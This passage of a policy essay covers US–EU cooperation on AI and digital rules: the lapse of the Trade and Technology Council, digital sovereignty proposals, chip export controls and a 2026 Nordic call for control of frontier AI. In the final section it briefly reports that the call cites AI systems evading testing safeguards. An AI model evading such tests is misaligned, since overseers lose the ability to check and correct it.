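The second was an agenda for the next US president and the next Commission, published a month before the 2024 US election. In *Transatlantic horizons*, Fried, Fleck and colleagues (2024) called for a "revamped TTC or similar mechanism" to keep the two sides talking. On AI, they wanted more cooperation on standards and argued that talks about implementing the AI Act would determine how compatible the two sets of rules became. This aim was more realistic than the 2023 one because the Act was now law and many of its details were still open. In one of the essays, Brattberg called for a slimmer TTC with one ministerial meeting a year and a small permanent secretariat.

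### Did the design fail, or did support end?

Outside assessments were similar. Brattberg, who wrote the Bertelsmann paper, is also a fellow at the Atlantic Council's Europe Center, so the paper is not a fully independent check on the Council's view. Brattberg called the TTC's impact mixed. It helped officials respond quickly to Russia's invasion with sanctions and export controls, but it did not produce a deal on green steel or critical minerals. Twice-yearly meetings pushed the working groups to announce something every six months, and many in industry and civil society had lost interest because they had little say.

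Brookings saw "early success" on AI but put less weight on it. It found that the two sides' principles overlapped almost perfectly but their rules had more differences than similarities, and it expected significant misalignment in areas such as hiring and lending. It doubted that work on standards would help much, because the EU might settle its standards before American regulators could take part. Delays to the European standards have left more time to cooperate than Brookings feared, but US policy changed in the meantime.

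The TTC stopped meeting after Trump returned to office in January 2025, though neither side appears to have announced a formal end. In June 2025 the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute, which had agreed to the Leuven dialogue, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brattberg had warned that Trump's officials might see the TTC as a relic of the Biden years and abandon it. Brattberg also predicted that technical cooperation on digital issues could continue without political direction, but that looks too hopeful. In April 2026 Calcara was still recommending a regular policy dialogue on AI and security so that the two sides could avoid surprises.

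The change of president explains when the TTC ended, but not why it had achieved so little on AI rules. In more than three years of support from both governments, it produced a glossary, a code of conduct and an agreement to talk. Calcara finds that cooperation on AI and security was limited even under Biden. In its last days, the Biden administration issued export rules for AI chips that gave some EU members, including Poland and Portugal, less access than others, despite the EU's single market and a TTC working group on export controls.

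The TTC did roughly what a forum without legal power could do, and a stronger design was not available. Neither side had the political support to reopen talks on a full trade agreement, and the EU would not negotiate over its digital laws. But the TTC was easy to abandon because it had no treaty behind it, no permanent staff and no role for legislators. By 2024 it had also lost much of the business interest that Rodríguez and Burwell had counted on to help it survive a change of government. The secretariat that Brattberg proposed might have preserved some of the technical work, but a few officials probably could not have kept the forum itself going against the wishes of a US president.

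## What do its authors propose now that US and EU policy have diverged?

After the TTC stopped meeting, the Council's authors turned to the more basic question of how much of its digital technology Europe should still get from American companies. Europeans call this issue digital sovereignty, and Burwell and Propp published their third report on it in January 2026.

Burwell and Propp found that the term still had no clear definition beyond the shared aim of less dependence, so everyone can define it to suit their own argument. They sort the related terms by subject. Strategic autonomy is about defense and foreign policy, and technological sovereignty is about industrial capacity, including solar panels and batteries. Digital sovereignty mostly concerns the online world, and they include the EU AI Act here, along with the EU's laws on data protection and online platforms. Narrower terms cover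 data, cloud services, online speech and cybersecurity.

A policy can serve one of these aims without serving another. If a German hospital keeps its records on servers in Frankfurt, the data stay in Europe, but the servers may still belong to Amazon and run on chips that Nvidia designed. Burwell and Propp cite a European Parliament report's estimate that the EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. In 2021, three American companies held 65% of the EU cloud market, and EU-based companies held less than 16%.

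### American pressure on EU digital rules

In February 2025, a month after Trump's inauguration, the White House called for tariffs against governments whose taxes, fines or regulations burden American companies unfairly. It named the EU's two platform laws as targets. The US–EU trade statement of August 2025 mentioned neither law, but four days later Trump threatened new tariffs on countries with digital taxes and platform rules. In November Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminum to changes in EU digital regulation. In December the administration barred five Europeans from entering the United States over their work on content moderation. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who helped design the Digital Services Act.

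Von der Leyen answered in September that "Europe will always decide for itself." According to Burwell and Propp, the debate in Europe was evenly divided until recently, and most national governments hesitated to discriminate against American suppliers. They argue that Trump's return pushed the search for independence "into hyperdrive." The timing is consistent with this, but the tariff threats strengthened an existing policy. Von der Leyen had chosen a commissioner for "tech sovereignty" in September 2024, before the US election. Europeans were also reacting to events outside digital policy, such as the brief halt in American intelligence sharing with Ukraine in early 2025, so nobody can say how much the tariffs contributed.

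The administration complains that EU rules discriminate against American companies and censor speech, and the complaint has some basis. American companies run about half of the very large platforms that face the strictest duties under the Digital Services Act, and at least one prominent member of the European Parliament said openly in 2021 that the aim was to counter their dominance. European banks have also lobbied to keep the biggest platforms out of a planned system for sharing financial data, a restriction that would mainly affect American companies.

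The record of fines is more mixed. In spring 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, and days later Ireland's data regulator fined the Chinese-owned TikTok €530 million. That September, Google was fined €2.95 billion under older competition law. The Commission is also investigating two Chinese shopping sites and several European pornography sites. American companies pay a large share of the fines because they hold a large share of the market, and much the same applies to the ITIF's complaint about the AI Act. The threats that Burwell and Propp describe concern platform laws and digital taxes far more than AI rules.

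### European owners or trusted suppliers?

Burwell and Propp see two ways to make Europe more sovereign. It could require suppliers to be European, or let foreign companies compete if they meet conditions that match the risk.

France has used the first for sensitive government data. Its SecNumCloud certificate requires cloud providers to be immune to non-EU law, which no American company can promise. In 2023 the EU's cybersecurity agency drafted similar rules for the whole EU. Member states disagreed over them, and Belgium proposed a compromise without the ownership limits. The agency had not issued a final version when Burwell and Propp wrote.

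Suppose a Spanish tax office wants to run an AI assistant on Microsoft's cloud. A rule based on ownership would exclude Microsoft, no matter what safeguards it offered. Under a rule based on risk, the office would ask what would happen if the data leaked or the service stopped, and Microsoft could qualify by keeping the data in Spain and limiting who can see it.

Burwell and Propp prefer the second approach, and most of their seven guidelines follow from it:

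1. Buy a costlier or weaker product because it is European only in rare cases.
2. Tone down the rhetoric. Washington should accept that the EU may regulate its own market, and Europeans should stop threatening broad restrictions.
3. Make data rules compatible, through agreements on privacy, police access to data and industrial data.
4. Sort foreign suppliers by how far Europe can trust them.
5. Limit sovereignty requirements to functions whose failure would harm the whole society or economy.
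6. Fit the type of requirement to the sector, and rarely restrict ownership.
7. Apply the rules in the same way in every member state.

They propose certifying suppliers on the model of FedRAMP, the system through which the US government approves cloud providers, including foreign ones, at three levels of strictness. They suggest deciding which suppliers to trust using criteria like those the EU wrote for mobile networks in 2020 with China in mind. One criterion is whether a supplier's home government can put pressure on the EU. An American company would have trouble meeting it after a year of tariff threats.

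The report has no guideline on the EU AI Act. It mentions AI mainly as a reason Europe needs more cloud capacity, and cites the G7's AI code of conduct as a possible starting point for compatible rules. The cloud debate still affects AI because companies usually run large models in rented data centers. A ban on American cloud providers would also limit which AI models a European ministry could use.

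### The chips underneath

Calcara's April 2026 brief is about Europe's dependence on American chips, which European ownership of the cloud would not remove. The Atlantic Council produced the brief with the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies. The brief lists only Calcara as author, but the Centre's page also lists Zach Meyers, the Centre's research director.

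The best example in the brief is the "AI diffusion rule," which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions, a larger group faced stricter licensing and limits on quantity, and rivals such as China faced strict controls or outright refusals. EU members were split between the first two groups. The second included Poland and Portugal, as well as Greece and the three Baltic states, all strong supporters of American security policy. The administration said it was concerned about smuggling. European leaders feared that the rule would undermine the single market, in which companies can move chips and sell computing services freely across borders.

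The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, on the grounds that it burdened American companies. Europe got what it wanted, but for reasons that had little to do with Europe. Calcara draws on this and similar episodes to identify three barriers to cooperation:

- **American policy is hard to predict.** In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, and by July it had allowed the sales again. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with roughly six times the processing performance, in return for 25% of the revenue. Europeans cannot tell whether the controls serve security, industrial policy or revenue, and they worry that a deal with Beijing could change them again.
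- **The EU has no united position on China.** Export controls touch on national security, which member states want to keep in their own hands.
- **Washington gives little weight to its allies' interests.** Calcara finds this under Biden as well, but thinks the second Trump administration has gone further, by treating allies mainly as export markets.

Calcara also argues that influence over AI will depend less on regulation alone and more on control of "choke points," the few supplies that everyone else needs. Europe has some of these, as the Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines that print circuits onto chips, and German companies make components for those machines. But Europe has only about 4% of the world's AI computing power, and the large AI data centers that the Commission wants to support will probably depend on American-designed chips.

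ASML's history complicates the argument. Washington pressed the Netherlands to restrict the company's sales to China, and reportedly considered using a rule that lets it control foreign products made with American technology. The Dutch tightened their controls. Although the Netherlands had a choke point that mattered to Washington, its government lacked the power to refuse. Calcara argues that Europe must learn to use such assets collectively, which depends on overcoming the second barrier. Regulation also gives Europe some leverage, since the largest American developers have so far accepted the AI Act's duties as a condition of selling there.

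Calcara considers a grand agreement on AI unrealistic for now and recommends regular dialogue, joint risk assessments, and closer contact with companies. A small, informal group of EU and US officials could share information about chip smuggling and coordinate enforcement. Calcara envisages a "club" of democracies only in the long run. It might include Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, and its members would share a market and the burdens of security policy.

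Calcara would start with older-generation chips, which are used in ordinary products. The EU and the United States both make and buy them, and both fear that China will flood the market and drive out other producers. Working together successfully on these chips could show Washington that the EU is a useful partner. It would not settle much about AI, though, because the two sides agree about older chips but disagree about which allies may buy the most advanced ones and who decides.

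### Two closed workshops

In August 2026 the Democracy + Tech Initiative published DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders*, by Mark Scott. The paper draws on two workshops, held in May and June, each attended by 14 to 18 officials, academics, and people from civil society and industry. The workshop rules barred attributing remarks to participants.

Microsoft funded the paper and had representatives among the workshop participants, all of whom Scott chose. Scott discloses this and marks which judgments came from the participants. The workshops are a good source of arguments, but a majority among 18 invited people is weak evidence of opinion in Europe, and Microsoft has a direct interest in whether the EU restricts foreign cloud companies.

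The paper's main idea is a "trust deficit", meaning that officials on each side have become wary of working with the other even where they agree. Participants thought the turning point came in early 2026, when the US government repeatedly demanded to acquire or control Greenland, a Danish territory. Because Denmark and the United States are both NATO members, these demands also weaken a suggestion in Burwell and Propp's report that Europe might use NATO membership to decide which countries' cybersecurity companies to trust.

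At the June workshop, participants meant three different things by digital sovereignty:

- Defensive sovereignty protects Europe from foreign coercion, access to its data or a cutoff of services.
- Offensive sovereignty builds up European companies so that they can compete.
- Political sovereignty sends a signal in response to lost trust, without necessarily dealing with a technical or legal risk.

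They thought the political meaning had become dominant, and that the EU had mixed all three meanings in its new Technology Sovereignty Package, published that June, without choosing one. The package includes a proposed law on cloud and AI with four levels of assurance. The lowest covers where data must stay, and the highest requires full EU ownership and control.

The strongest argument for European ownership at the workshop was that the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American police order a cloud provider with a presence in the United States to hand over data, even if the data is stored in Europe. A promise in a contract doesn't change that. Some participants therefore saw European ownership as necessary for legal independence and rejected the charge of protectionism. Supporters of a "Eurostack," a full set of European digital infrastructure, add that Europe's companies could catch up with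 enough time and support.

Opponents replied that broad ownership rules would raise costs and reduce capacity, and might leave Europe dependent on local suppliers that are not yet big enough. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had concluded in 2024 that it was too late for Europe to build systematic challengers to the biggest American cloud companies. Both sides have a point, depending on the use. Legal independence can justify a worse and more expensive service for military or intelligence data, but probably not for a town's parking permits.

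DFRLab recommends much the same division. The EU should reserve ownership requirements for national security and core state functions, and rely elsewhere on systems that let customers switch providers. It should also commission a study of what European ownership would achieve that common technical standards could not. Groups of member states could buy computing capacity together without waiting for all 27. Joint projects with countries such as Canada and Britain should be narrow and technical.

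The other recommendations concern police access to data. Since 18 August 2026, an EU regulation has let investigators order data directly from foreign providers. If a Spanish prosecutor orders an American company to hand over a suspect's emails, US law may forbid the company to comply. An agreement between the EU and the US would resolve the conflict, but talks have stalled. The paper recommends that technical experts resume talks and that the EU publish how often such conflicts occur. It also recommends that Washington explain how oversight of Europeans' data will remain independent after a Supreme Court ruling that gave the president more power to remove regulators.

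### An "allied AI stack"

The Atlantic Council's AI commission addressed Washington more directly in *US leadership in the age of AI* (June 2026). It argued that exporting an all-American "AI stack" of chips, data centers, models and software would make allies fear dependence on the United States. It proposed an "allied AI stack" that combines American and partner technology. Allies could fill American gaps in areas such as chip manufacturing, memory and critical minerals.

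The commission wants the United States to write safety and security standards with its allies and promote them through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. It also wants governments that test advanced models, including the American and British ones, to share their results, and it proposes a common system for passing on warnings about AI risks in real time. It urged Washington to discuss the AI Act's high-risk rules with Europeans early. It expected those rules to take effect in August 2026, but they have since been delayed, which leaves about sixteen more months for such talks.

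The commissioners included staff of Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic, all of which would gain from open allied markets. Even so, the commission concluded that allies doubt Washington's intentions and have reasons to, an uncomfortable finding for an American audience. It recommends that the United States present itself as a reliable partner and give allies contingency plans and "better assurances" that services will continue in a crisis. It does not explain what would make those assurances binding, though a European government that saw chip rules change several times in 2025 would probably want more than a promise.

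| Proposal | Washington would have to | Brussels would have to |
|---|---|---|
| Burwell and Propp | Drop its threats over digital rules and reach data agreements | Keep ownership rules rare, certify trusted foreign suppliers and hold member states to common rules |
| Calcara | Consult allies before it changes export controls | Find a common line on China and share the work of enforcement |
| DFRLab | Resume technical talks and explain its oversight of data | Define the four assurance levels narrowly and study the trade-offs |
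| Atlantic Council | Write standards with allies, share test results and guarantee continuity of service | Accept common standards and coordinate export controls |

The workshop paper's advice is the easiest to carry out because most of it is for Europeans, who could follow it without American help. Burwell and Propp also ask more of Brussels than of Washington, although the problem they describe at greatest length is American threats. Calcara's group would cost almost nothing, but Washington would have to share its plans before acting. The commission's plan would bring the most change, but it would also require the most from a US administration that prefers to sell American technology.

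### Safety rules without Washington

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched an appeal to keep the most advanced AI under human control. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission were calling for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. By early November, about 30 countries had signed, including Canada and South Africa, according to *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (Teraz.sk, 2026).

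The United States opposes international regulation of AI, arguing that it would hold back innovation, and Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax." Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, promised to keep seeking an international agreement anyway. Virkkunen argued that good regulation builds the trust that innovation needs.

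This goes further than the AI commission's plan to share test results, since companies would have to take part. But most of the companies with the strongest models are American, and an international body could hardly inspect them in the US without the US government's consent. Its members could instead make testing a condition of selling in their markets. The EU AI Act could support this, though Uuk notes that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people.

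Several of these governments now link AI safety with digital sovereignty. According to *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026), Nordic and Baltic ministers adopted a joint statement on digital sovereignty and overreliance on a few providers on 9 November. Norway will make the safety of advanced AI its priority when it chairs the group's digital work in 2027. The group includes Denmark, which had faced the demands over Greenland, and the three Baltic states, which the 2025 chip rule had placed under stricter limits.
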